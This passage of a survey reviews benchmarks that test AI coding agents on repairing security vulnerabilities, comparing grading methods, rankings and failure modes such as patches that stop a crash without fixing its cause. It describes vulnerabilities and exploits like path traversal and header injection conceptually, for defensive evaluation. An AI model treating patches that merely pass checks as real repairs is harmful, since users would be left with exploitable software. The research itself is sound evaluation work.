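| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
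| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenCode | 45.3% | 64.0% | $0.96 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

The leaders are within three points of one another on pass@1, and the best choice depends on the intended use. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, compared with 182 for GPT-6 Astra, so it gains more from retries. But GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks compared with 132 for Claude Opus 5.5, and consistency may matter more for unattended use.

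DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the outlier on cost, scored 9.5 points below Claude Opus 5.5 at about a fiftieth of the price. A project with good tests of its own could afford to run it many times and keep a patch that passes them.

The hardest class of weakness was trust boundaries and request handling, where the best agent scored 58.3% and the average was 44.7%. This class includes server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Authentication and sessions came next, with a best score of 59.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on cryptography and secrets, one of the easier classes. The hard classes may be difficult because their flaws often depend on who should be allowed to do what, which an agent has to work out from the whole application, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The classes are small, and trust boundaries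 has only 18 tasks, so one task passed on all four attempts adds more than five points to an agent's score.

Combining agents also helps. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, while 20 tasks went unsolved by all eleven agents.

### SecProbe

Agents must also find the flaws themselves in SecProbe, but its repositories are written from scratch by AI agents. Luo, Huang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind CVE-Factory, used it to produce 353 tasks in six languages, covering 151 types of weakness (CWEs). The best agent made successful repairs in only 28.33% of the tasks.

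#### How the tasks are made

Five agents, all running GPT-5.6-Luna, build each task. One researches the type of weakness online, and another designs an application where it could plausibly occur. A third plans the functionality tests and the exploits. A fourth writes the tests and both a secure and a vulnerable version of the application, and a fifth reviews the result. Generating a task costs about $0.64.

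The reviewer's verdict is only advisory. A validation program decides whether to admit the task, using a hidden grader that gives each version a score from 0 to 100:

- The secure version must score exactly 100.
- The vulnerable version must pass the visible functionality tests and score between 15 and 75.
- The program also makes several damaged copies of the secure version, each with a security defence weakened. Every copy must score 80 or less, which shows that the grader notices the damage.

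The agent sees the specification, the vulnerable repository and the visible tests. It passes only with a score of 100. Each task contains at least three separate flaws, so an agent that repairs only two still fails. The vulnerable versions score 44.5 on average before any repair, so partial scores overstate the agent's progress.

In one task, a server was supposed to give vault files only to registered callers. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped requests from leaving the permitted folder but kept an exception for callers whose names began with `public-`, so an unregistered caller named `public-guest` could still read a restricted file. Partial repairs like this were the most common failure among the 253 failed attempts that Luo, Huang and colleagues classified, at 37.9%. In another 22.9%, the agent misdiagnosed the flaw or edited the wrong place.

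Even this grader accepts some bad patches. In a sample of 100 patches that passed the tests, a security expert judged 8 incomplete. That rate is far below the 38% and 46% in the contest audit, but the two studies used different flaws, agents and reviewers, so the gap can't be attributed to better tests alone.

#### The item-response model

SecProbe chooses its tasks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that agent *j* repairs task *i* is

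$$\Pr(y_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(\alpha_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. The task's discrimination, α, controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. An agent with an ability of 1.5 has a σ(1.5 × 1) = 82% chance of repairing the flaw, and an agent with an ability of −0.5 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the result would be much weaker evidence of which agent was better.

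The information from one attempt is α²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. For an agent with an ability of 0.5, *p* is one half on both versions of the task. The sharper version gives 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.56, and the blunter one gives 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.06, or one-ninth as much. An attempt also gives little information when the task is far too easy or too hard for the agent, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero.

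After each round of testing, SecProbe looks for ability levels with many agents but little information from the existing tasks. It then selects tasks of roughly matching difficulty, or generates them if none exist. Luo, Huang and colleagues reached their target precision with 244 tasks this way, compared with 346 when they generated the tasks all at once.

This makes testing cheaper, but it also makes the 28.33% depend on how hard the researchers chose to make the tasks. In a separate experiment, they made easy, medium and hard versions of 30 tasks, keeping the weakness and the type of software the same. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0% of its attempts on the easy versions and 13.3% on the hard ones. Researchers can use SecProbe to compare agents, but its pass rates are a poor guide to the share of flaws an agent could repair in real software.

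### Why GLM-5.3 is first on one benchmark and last on the other

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came first of nine models on SecProbe and last of eleven on CWE-bench. The two benchmarks are meant to measure much the same skill, but they differ in many ways.

| | CWE-bench | SecProbe |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's pass rate | 42.0% (11th of 11) | 26.9% and 28.3% in two harnesses (1st of 9 in both) |
| Some of its rivals | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
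| Harness | OpenCode for GLM-5.3 and seven others; Claude Code, Codex or Antigravity for the rest | mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2 for every model |
| Repositories | Real projects | Written by AI agents, with a median of 1,009 lines of code |
| Flaws to repair | One type of weakness, in an undisclosed number of places | At least three flaws |
| Time limit | One hour | Two hours |
| Refused requests | Count as failures | No separate figures |

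Much of the conflict comes from the choice of models. GLM-5.3 is the only model in both studies, so no pair of models changes order between them. Several of the models it was compared with on CWE-bench are newer versions of the ones it beat on SecProbe. The two rankings could both be right if GLM-5.3 is better than every older model and worse than every newer one.

The margins are also small. On SecProbe, GLM-5.3's best score works out to 100 of the 353 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same harness to 92, a difference that could easily be luck. On CWE-bench, GLM-5.3 came last in a close group of five, 3.3 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it beat Kimi on the public tasks and Mistral Large 4 on pass@4.

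The comparison with DeepSeek is harder to explain this way. GLM-5.3 finished a little ahead of DeepSeek-V4 Pro on SecProbe but 15.6 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on CWE-bench. The newer DeepSeek model may simply be much better, but the gap is large enough that the design of the benchmarks may also have contributed.

Some evidence suggests that the strictness of grading affects how the models rank. On SecProbe, Kimi K3 had the highest average score in both harnesses, so GLM-5.3 leads only when partial repairs get no credit. Strictness probably also explains part of the gap between SecProbe's 28% and CWE-bench's 67%. It doesn't explain GLM-5.3's last place on CWE-bench, which also gives no credit for partial repairs.

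The harness may be a cause, but neither study isolates its effect on GLM-5.3. Muse Wonder scored 66.1% in OpenCode, so OpenCode can't be a handicap for every model, but it might still work poorly with GLM-5.3. On SecProbe, changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's score by only 1.4 points, but neither harness was OpenCode.

Refusals could have helped GLM-5.3 on SecProbe if its rivals' safety filters blocked more of the tasks. On CWE-bench, refusals would have hurt GLM-5.3 only if its provider refused many requests, and the leading models did well there despite the same rule. Neither paper reports refusal rates by model, so this is conjecture.

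GLM-5.3 may also do relatively well on small, tidy programs and worse on large, messy ones. Luo, Huang and colleagues found that more complex repositories lowered the pass rate by 8 points, but they tested this only with GPT-5.6 Sol. The shorter time limit on CWE-bench might also have hurt GLM-5.3 if it works slowly, but there are no figures to check this.

Someone could settle much of this fairly cheaply by running GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on SecProbe and the 100 public CWE-bench tasks, with the same harness and time limit. If GLM-5.3 won on both, its last place on CWE-bench would mostly reflect newer competitors. If the order reversed between the two benchmarks, the repositories or the grading would be the likely cause.

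## Tests of whether a patch repairs the cause

In the audit of the AI Cyber Challenge, experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check. Expert review takes too long for most benchmarks, so two groups of researchers have built stricter automatic checks and used them to regrade patches that stop the original proof of concept (PoC).

Patches that pass tests without repairing the program predate language models. Early repair tools such as GenProg searched through variants of a program for one that passed a set of tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how researchers later reran archived patches and found some that passed the tests but broke the program. Some of the test harnesses checked only a weak stand-in for the correct output, and the setup for the programming language PHP used the patched interpreter to help judge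 its own tests. Novice programmers also wrote patches that fitted the available tests too closely.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

Dang Le, Wenxuan Shi and Xinyu Xing of Northwestern University use a bug in PHP's `range()` function as an example in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. The function returns a list of evenly spaced values, such as the numbers from 1 to 4 for `range(1, 4)` or the letters from a to d for `range('a', 'd')`. It has to work out whether its arguments are text or numbers, and a bug in this step made some calls crash PHP.

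PHP gives each type an internal number, such as 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. `range()` added the type numbers of its two arguments and treated both as strings if the total was at least 12. Two strings add up to 12, but so do a floating-point number and an array. The call `range(9.9, [])` could therefore make PHP treat 9.9 as a string, read memory at a meaningless address and crash.

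There are at least two ways to stop the crash. PHP's maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check for mixed types, so that mixed arguments go to the code for numbers. A more defensive patch keeps the addition but checks the types just before the unsafe string access, and raises an error if either argument isn't a string.

When PHP runs `range(9.9, '0')`, it is supposed to convert the string `'0'` to a number and count down from 9.9. It does this with the maintainers' patch, but with the defensive patch it raises a `ValueError`, so a website that relied on such a call would break after the security update.

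Le, Shi and Xing grade patches in four phases. They build the project, run the PoC ten times in case the crash is intermittent, and run the project's existing regression tests. Finally, they add the developer's test, which the maintainers wrote with their own fix, and run the suite again.

| Phase | Maintainers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Passes | Passes |
| PoC | No crash | No crash |
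| Existing regression tests | Passes | Passes |
| Developer's test: `range(9.9, '0')` returns the expected list | Passes | Fails with a `ValueError` |

The paper gives the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, but the title of the PHP issue it cites has `range(9.9, '0')`. The comparison is valid with either call, because a patch fails the PoC phase only if the program crashes, and a `ValueError` is not a crash.

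### Three Claude models on 112 bugs

To measure how often this happens, Le, Shi and Xing collected 112 bugs (62 in Go, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. They kept a bug only if its fix came with a meaningful test and the maintainers' patch passed all four phases. They ran three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The agents received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

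| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes existing tests | Passes developer's test | Stops the PoC but fails the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 patches |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 bugs but passed the developer's tests for only 68. A benchmark that only reran the PoC would have counted the other 33 as repairs. Also running the project's existing tests would have caught at most 6 of those 33, because Opus 4.7 failed those tests on only 6 of the 112 bugs. The other 27 or more would still have counted as repairs. This is unsurprising, since the existing tests had also missed the original bugs.

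Le, Shi and Xing don't sort the 33 patches by cause of failure. Some may reject valid inputs, as the defensive PHP patch does, and others may leave the bug reachable by another route. The gap between stopping the crash and passing the developer's tests was especially wide in C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the crash for 23 of the 25 bugs but passed the tests for only 9.

They conclude that newer models have improved much faster at stopping crashes than at passing developer's tests. Their numbers only partly support this. Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the PoC pass rate rose by 12.5 points, less than the 16.9-point rise in the developer's test pass rate. The conclusion is better supported by the failure rates, since PoC failures fell by more than half and developer's test failures by about 30%. The last model also comes from the larger Opus line rather than the Sonnet line,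 so the change reflects more than the passage of time. It's safer to conclude that a large gap between the two pass rates remained even for the best of the three models.

Grading can also mark a correct fix as a failure. In a separate run, Claude Code correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework, and updated a test to cover the fix. The maintainers had edited the same test file, so the grading script couldn't add their test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of the bugs in one full run. To avoid this, the researchers' harness restores the affected test files before adding the maintainers' test.

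### A guard at the crash site

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to check patches without relying on a developer's test, which the maintainers may not have written. They illustrate the need for this with CVE-2022-1276, a bug in mruby, a small Ruby interpreter.

The interpreter compiles a program into simple instructions called bytecode, which a virtual machine executes. For a call with up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. For 15 or more, it packs them into an array in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine whether to read them from separate slots or from an array.

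The bug affects assignments that replace part of a string. If such an assignment has 13 ordinary arguments, a keyword argument and the value being assigned bring the total to 15, so the compiler should pack them. But the packing check used a fixed limit of 14 ordinary arguments instead of the 13 needed here, so the compiler left them unpacked. Given 15 arguments, the virtual machine then treated the contents of the first slot as an array and read memory it shouldn't have.

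The sanitizer's report shows the crash in the virtual machine, because the compiler had already finished its work. An agent given this bug added a check at the crash site that the first slot really contains an array. This stops the PoC, but the compiler still makes the original mistake:

- Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments without the new check. A similar assignment to part of an array can still cause an out-of-bounds read.
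- If the first argument happens to be a genuine array, it passes the check. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program silently continues with the wrong values.

The developers corrected the limit in the compiler, which removes both problems.

Shallow patches like this may be common. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash trace (the call stack at the moment of the crash). In 92 tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the trace, but 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still edited functions on the trace and stopped the PoC. An edit's location doesn't prove it wrong, since a bug can have more than one sound repair.

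### How PatchBench makes its tasks

PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and it gives agents the sanitizer report, the PoC and the whole repository. Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, the dataset of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs, and kept only bugs whose developers had fixed functions that weren't on the crash trace. They also limited how closely the route to the fix could resemble the route to the crash:

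$$\rho = \frac{|F_p \cap F_c|}{|F_p \cup F_c|} \le \frac{1}{2}$$

Here *F*ₚ is the set of functions on the call stack when the PoC first reaches the code that the developers changed, and *F*c is the set on the stack at the crash. For example, suppose the stack contains `main`, `load`, `compile` and `pack` when the program first reaches the changed code, and `main`, `load`, `run` and `read_args` when it crashes. Two of the six different functions are on both stacks, so ρ is one third and the bug qualifies.

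The next step makes it harder for an agent to reuse a remembered fix. The researchers reverse the developers' patch to get a set of edits that restores the bug, then apply those edits to newer versions of the project. They use a binary search to find a recent version where the project still compiles, the PoC causes the same error and the developers' patch still stops it. They then rewrite the code around the bug without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into its own function. After these changes, even a perfectly memorized copy of the original patch should no longer fit the code.

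Finally, they write a reference patch for each task by hand, based on the developers' patch, because a commit labelled as a security fix may not be one. ARVO lists one commit as the fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia, but the commit only changed the width of a data type, which altered how the fuzzing program interpreted the PoC. The PoC stopped working, but the overflow remained. The researchers discard bugs with fixes like this and remove unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

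### Crashing inputs and harmless ones

To test a patch on more than one PoC, Shen and colleagues generate inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ways, for ten minutes each. A directed fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program and then branches off. A conventional fuzzer explores more widely. The directed fuzzer produced a median of 33 new PoC variants per bug, compared with 4 for the conventional one.

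They run each input on both the vulnerable program and a copy with the reference patch. If an input crashes the vulnerable program but not the reference-patched copy, it counts as a PoC variant. If it crashes neither, it counts as benign. A submitted patch then has to pass four checks:

- No PoC variant may cause a sanitizer error. The patched program can reject the input or process it safely.
- No benign input may cause a sanitizer error.
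- The output for each benign input must match the output of the reference-patched copy.
- Every unit test that passes on the reference-patched copy must also pass with the submitted patch.

Output here means the program's results, such as decoded values or generated files, not the internal states that AutoPatchBench compares. The researchers also run the reference-patched copy three times and discard inputs whose output varies between runs.

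Comparing the patched program's output with the vulnerable program's would be simpler, but it would penalise some correct repairs. In mruby, for example, a compiler repair changes the result of some calls that never crashed, because the old result was wrong.

### Eleven agents on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues tested eight general-purpose agents and the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge (Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck). They disabled web search and let each system spend $5 per task, but allowed Atlantis $20 because it runs four sets of agents at once. An agent solves a task if its patch passes all four checks.

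| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops every PoC variant | Passes the benign-input checks and unit tests | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
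| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

In counts, 207 of Codex's 213 patches stopped the original PoC, and 174 stopped every variant. Only 126 of those 174 also preserved the program's behaviour. The behaviour checks ruled out 48 patches that had passed the full security check, more than the 33 that the variants had ruled out.

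On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so checking only the PoC inflated the score by a factor of 1.83. The factor ranged from 1.57 for RoboDuck to 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, so the agents' ranking changed too. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth at stopping the PoC and eighth at solving tasks.

Dividing other benchmarks' scores by 1.83 would not correct them accurately, because PatchBench contains only bugs whose original fix lies off the crash trace. A superficial patch is most likely to pass a PoC check on bugs of this kind, and they make up only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks. Codex's SEC-bench score of 97.3% probably overstates how many bugs it repaired, but PatchBench doesn't show by how much.

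Raising the budget to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents.

The contest systems, though built for this job, did worse than general-purpose agents with the same model. RoboDuck stops if a patch fails to apply, and Buttercup often couldn't find the relevant code. Shen and colleagues suggest that Atlantis is limited by fixed procedures designed for weaker models, such as restricting one of its agents to editing a single function.

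#### How the patches fail

The most common failure was an incomplete check near the crash, as in mruby. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original PoC but failed PatchBench's checks. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different lists.

Some patches prevented the crash but changed the program's output. A loop in assimp, a library for 3D models, could skip a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections. Less often, a patch added a check so broad that it rejected valid inputs.

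#### What the checks still miss

Fuzzing for twenty minutes can't reach every path through a program. When Shen and colleagues reviewed the accepted patches by hand, 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's had left the cause partly in place. For Codex, that is about 9 of 126 patches, and excluding them would lower its solve rate to roughly 55%.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, also found differences that their automatic checks had missed. They compared Codex with Kumushi, their own repair agent, on 178 C and C++ bugs. The three automatic checks, which used the original PoC, the projects' tests and fuzzed PoC variants, showed no significant difference between the agents. For 144 bugs, both agents produced a patch that passed, and experts compared the two patches without knowing which agent had written each. They preferred Kumushi's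 patch for 68 bugs and Codex's for 39, and rated the other 37 pairs as equal. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0065). None of the automatic checks compared outputs on benign inputs, so a check that does, like PatchBench's, might have detected part of the difference.

### When a good patch differs from the maintainers' patch

These stricter checks may reject a valid patch because it differs from the maintainers' fix. There may be several reasonable ways to handle a bad input, and a test that requires the maintainers' choice would reject the others. A developer's test might even call a helper function that exists only in the maintainers' patch.

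This objection is fairly weak for the PHP example. PHP's manual allows a mix of numbers and strings in `range()`, so the defensive patch breaks documented behaviour, and an agent could have learned this without seeing the maintainers' test. The objection is harder to dismiss for the 33 Opus 4.7 patches as a group, because Le, Shi and Xing don't report how many a maintainer would have accepted.

They use the maintainers' tests instead of writing their own, and adjust only details such as output formatting. They acknowledge that some of these tests may be incomplete or too narrow. They consider a pass evidence that a patch is closer to the maintainers' intent, not proof that it is correct, and they recommend treating the pass rate as a lower bound on real patch quality.

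Shen and colleagues deal with the problem by comparing behaviour. An agent can edit any part of the program and handle malicious inputs however it chooses, as long as the results on benign inputs match. Removing this output comparison would raise the average solve rate by 8.1 points, and 18 Codex patches failed that check alone. The researchers read all 18, as the patches most likely to have been rejected unfairly, and judged every one to be a bad patch. That is good evidence for the output comparison, although they were reviewing their own benchmark and don't report a similar review of patches that failed only the unit tests.

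The contest audit provides an outside comparison, because experts judged the patches directly. They rejected 38% of Claude Code's. Among patches that stopped the PoC, the developers' tests rejected 33% of Opus 4.7's, and PatchBench rejected 39% of Codex's. These rates are close partly by luck, since the bugs, agents and earlier checks all differed. But if the stricter tests were mostly rejecting patches over harmless differences, the experts would probably have rejected a much smaller share than the tests did.

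### When the maintainers' patch is incomplete

Using the maintainers' fix as the standard also assumes that the fix works. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from plexus-utils, a Java library that had a path traversal flaw much like the file server's. If a malicious archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library would write it outside the folder chosen for extraction.

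In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, this blocks `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. But `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` also begins with `/tmp/x/target`, so an archive could still write to a neighbouring folder. More than nine years later, the maintainers changed the check to canonicalise both paths and require a separator after the folder's name. A benchmark based on the 2016 fix could have accepted a patch with the same flaw.

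Estimates of how often security patches are defective vary. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% leaving the flaw partly open and 5% introducing a new one. Iranmanesh and colleagues found possible gaps in the official fixes for 40 of the 101 CVEs they studied. Their figure may be higher because they were looking for working exploits. Maintainers have since closed 14 of these gaps.

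The researchers instead judge a patch by attacking it. They wrote 324 exploits that the official fixes block and 66 that still work after those fixes, and hid all of them from the agents. The second set lets a patch get credit for being better than the official one. This method also exposed weak patches from an earlier repair system, LoopRepair, which had tested each of its patches against a single crashing input and accepted patches for 30 of 40 bugs. The researchers could measure the result for 39 bugs, and for only 10 of them did LoopRepair's patch block all of that bug's exploits in the first set.

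P2Patch uses attacks to test each patch during the repair. One agent writes a proof-of-concept exploit, and another writes a patch that blocks it. The attacking agent then tries to break the patched program with a different exploit for the same flaw. If it succeeds, the patching agent has to block that exploit too, and the process continues for up to four rounds. P2Patch doesn't need a reference patch, so a maintainer could use the approach on a newly discovered flaw.

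In 41 of 101 runs (41%) with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked its original PoC. The true rate of distinct attacks may be somewhat lower, because P2Patch confirms that each new exploit works but can't fully check that it differs from earlier ones. With three other models, the rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

P2Patch's extra rounds improved the final patches. A single repair attempt blocked an average of 78.1% of the hidden exploits that the official fixes stop, while P2Patch blocked 84.7%. For exploits that the official fixes miss, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per bug. In four runs the attacker was still finding new exploits in the last round, so a longer search might have found more.

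## Comparisons of what agents know with the code they write

Researchers test a model's security knowledge separately from its code because a failed code test doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or didn't apply it. An agent that leaves a vulnerability in a file server may never have learned to resolve a path before checking it, or it may know the rule and not have applied it. More security material in training could help in the first case but might do little in the second.

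*SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the security principles a model can explain with those it carries out in code, which the paper calls actuation. Its framework, KAUGE (Knowledge-Actuation Unified Gap Evaluation), evaluates the shortfall between the two, called the knowledge-actuation gap. KAUGE tests models on writing new code, not on repairing existing code.

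### KAUGE's three layers

The first layer tests knowledge of secure-coding rules. Patir and colleagues collected 456 of them, 218 from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, and 238 from the CERT coding standards for C and C++. Each rule is an instruction to programmers, such as to canonicalise a path before opening a file, whereas a CWE is a type of mistake. One language model turned the rules into questions with fixed answers, and another discarded the badly formed ones, leaving 6,382 questions.

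The questions cover what a rule means, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. In one, a web application returns another user's profile without checking permissions, and the model has to decide whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check. A person reviewed 100 questions and found that 93 had the right reference answer and 84 tested the intended rule.

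The second layer tests code, using two existing benchmarks. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 small tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages, and is unrelated to CWE-bench. Each task is to write one function, which is tested separately for functionality and security. The prompts never mention security, because many developers don't mention it either. Every task has a reference solution that passes both sets of tests, so it is possible to satisfy both.

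*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each of which is to write a whole web backend, the server side of a web application. The tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and the benchmark runs exploits against the finished applications. On both benchmarks, KAUGE gives credit only to code that works and resists the attack, much like the R = S × F rule.

The third layer examines how the code achieved its result. For each of 176 exploits, Patir and colleagues listed the sets of principles that would stop it, such as "A and B, or C alone". Two language models then judged whether each working program carried out every principle in at least one set. Their verdicts matched a person's about 82% of the time, so this layer is better for explaining failures than for counting them precisely.

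### Knowledge scores and code scores

The table shows results for ten models working without tools. The Knowledge column gives each model's average score on the questions. The other columns give the share of tasks for which the model wrote working, secure code in one attempt.

| Model | Knowledge | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3% | 60.5% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 90.5% | 58.8% | 34.9% |
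| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1% | 55.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 91.3% | 47.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6% | 41.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.7% | 40.3% | 11.5% |
| SafeCoder | 90.3% | 40.3% | 8.4% |
| PurpCodeRL | 88.9% | 30.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2% | 29.4% | 0.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 74.4% | 21.8% | 0.5% |

SafeCoder and PurpCodeRL are versions of Qwen2.5-14B with extra security training. The paper's appendix lists SafeCoder's BaxBench score as 4.8% instead of 8.4%, but SafeCoder's rank is the same either way.

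Models that know more about security tend to write more secure code. The rank correlation between knowledge scores and secure-coding scores is 0.71 for CWEval (p = 0.025) and 0.63 for BaxBench (p = 0.056), where 1 would mean that both scores put the models in the same order. A generally stronger model is likely to do better on both kinds of test, so the correlation doesn't show that teaching a model more rules would improve its code. Nine of the ten models also have knowledge scores within about four points of one another, although their CWEval scores range from 29.4% to 60.5%.

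Agents' ability to write secure code still lags well behind their security knowledge. Patir and colleagues report a gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench, for four models with various prompts and tools. A simple average of the nine combinations in their main results gives about 39 and 72 points, so the CWEval figure should be treated with some caution.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the knowledge and coding scores aren't on the same scale. Five of the nine question formats on the knowledge exam offer only two answers, so guessing would get about half of those questions right. The coding score also falls when a program doesn't work. And since the knowledge score is an average over all the rules, it doesn't show whether a model knew the particular rule it broke.

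A cleaner measure is the share of attempts that produce working but insecure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 32 models on CWEval, with 100 attempts per task. Among the newest flagship models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models generally write more secure code than older ones, but no model family has closed the gap between working code and secure code.

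### Four outcomes for working code

KAUGE sorts working programs by whether they block the exploit and whether they carry out the expected defence:

| Outcome | Blocks the exploit? | Carries out the expected defence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled success | Yes | Yes | A database query passes the username and password as separate parameters, so an attacker can't rewrite the query |
| Secure by other means | Yes | No | Code that writes files checks that the resolved path stays inside the permitted folder, a defence missing from the formula |
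| Compliant but vulnerable | No | Yes | Code that sets an HTTP header validates the value, but for the wrong property |
| Actuation failure | No | No | A web page inserts a user's text into its HTML without escaping it |

The path example reflects a limit of the formula more than a flaw in the code. Checking where a resolved path leads is close to the repair that MITRE recommends for path traversal, but the formula required an allow-list or a particular form of canonicalisation. Patir and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas don't cover every valid defence. These omissions may partly explain why more results were secure without the expected defence (1,100) than were vulnerable despite having it (287).

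In the header example, a model applied a rule too loosely. An attacker who can put line breaks in an HTTP header can add other headers or control the body of the response. SafeCoder's program checked only that the value was valid UTF-8, a standard text encoding. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the check didn't stop the attack. "Validate the input" was the right principle, but it was too general to identify what to check for. Santos de Moura and colleagues found much the same mistake across model families, in code that carefully checked a header's type but left the line breaks in its value.

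In the unescaped web page, SafeCoder's program applied no relevant defence. Patir and colleagues say the model doesn't lack the knowledge, because it can explain output encoding when asked. The model's high scores make this plausible, but asking it about the code it has just written would test this more directly.

### Agents that copy vulnerabilities

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran that test as part of a larger experiment in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave agents the same programming task in two versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. Any systematic difference in the results must come from the surrounding code.

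The first experiment had 96 tasks, each asking for a new web backend in a repository that already held up to five finished applications the agent didn't need. Three agents made three attempts at each task: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Claude Code with GLM 5.3, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new backends that worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

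The second experiment used real C and C++ projects and added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the other three models. Sun and colleagues removed the code at 20 places where developers had once fixed a memory bug, then asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention the bug. Each agent made five attempts per task in each version of the repository.

One task is from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The agent has to append two bytes to a path stored in a fixed-size array, which overflows if the path is already too long. The driver for another card, MyEID, does the same job, and it checks the length first in the secure version of the repository but not in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol read this driver in both versions and copied its logic, so it omitted the check in the insecure version, where the PoC crashed the program.

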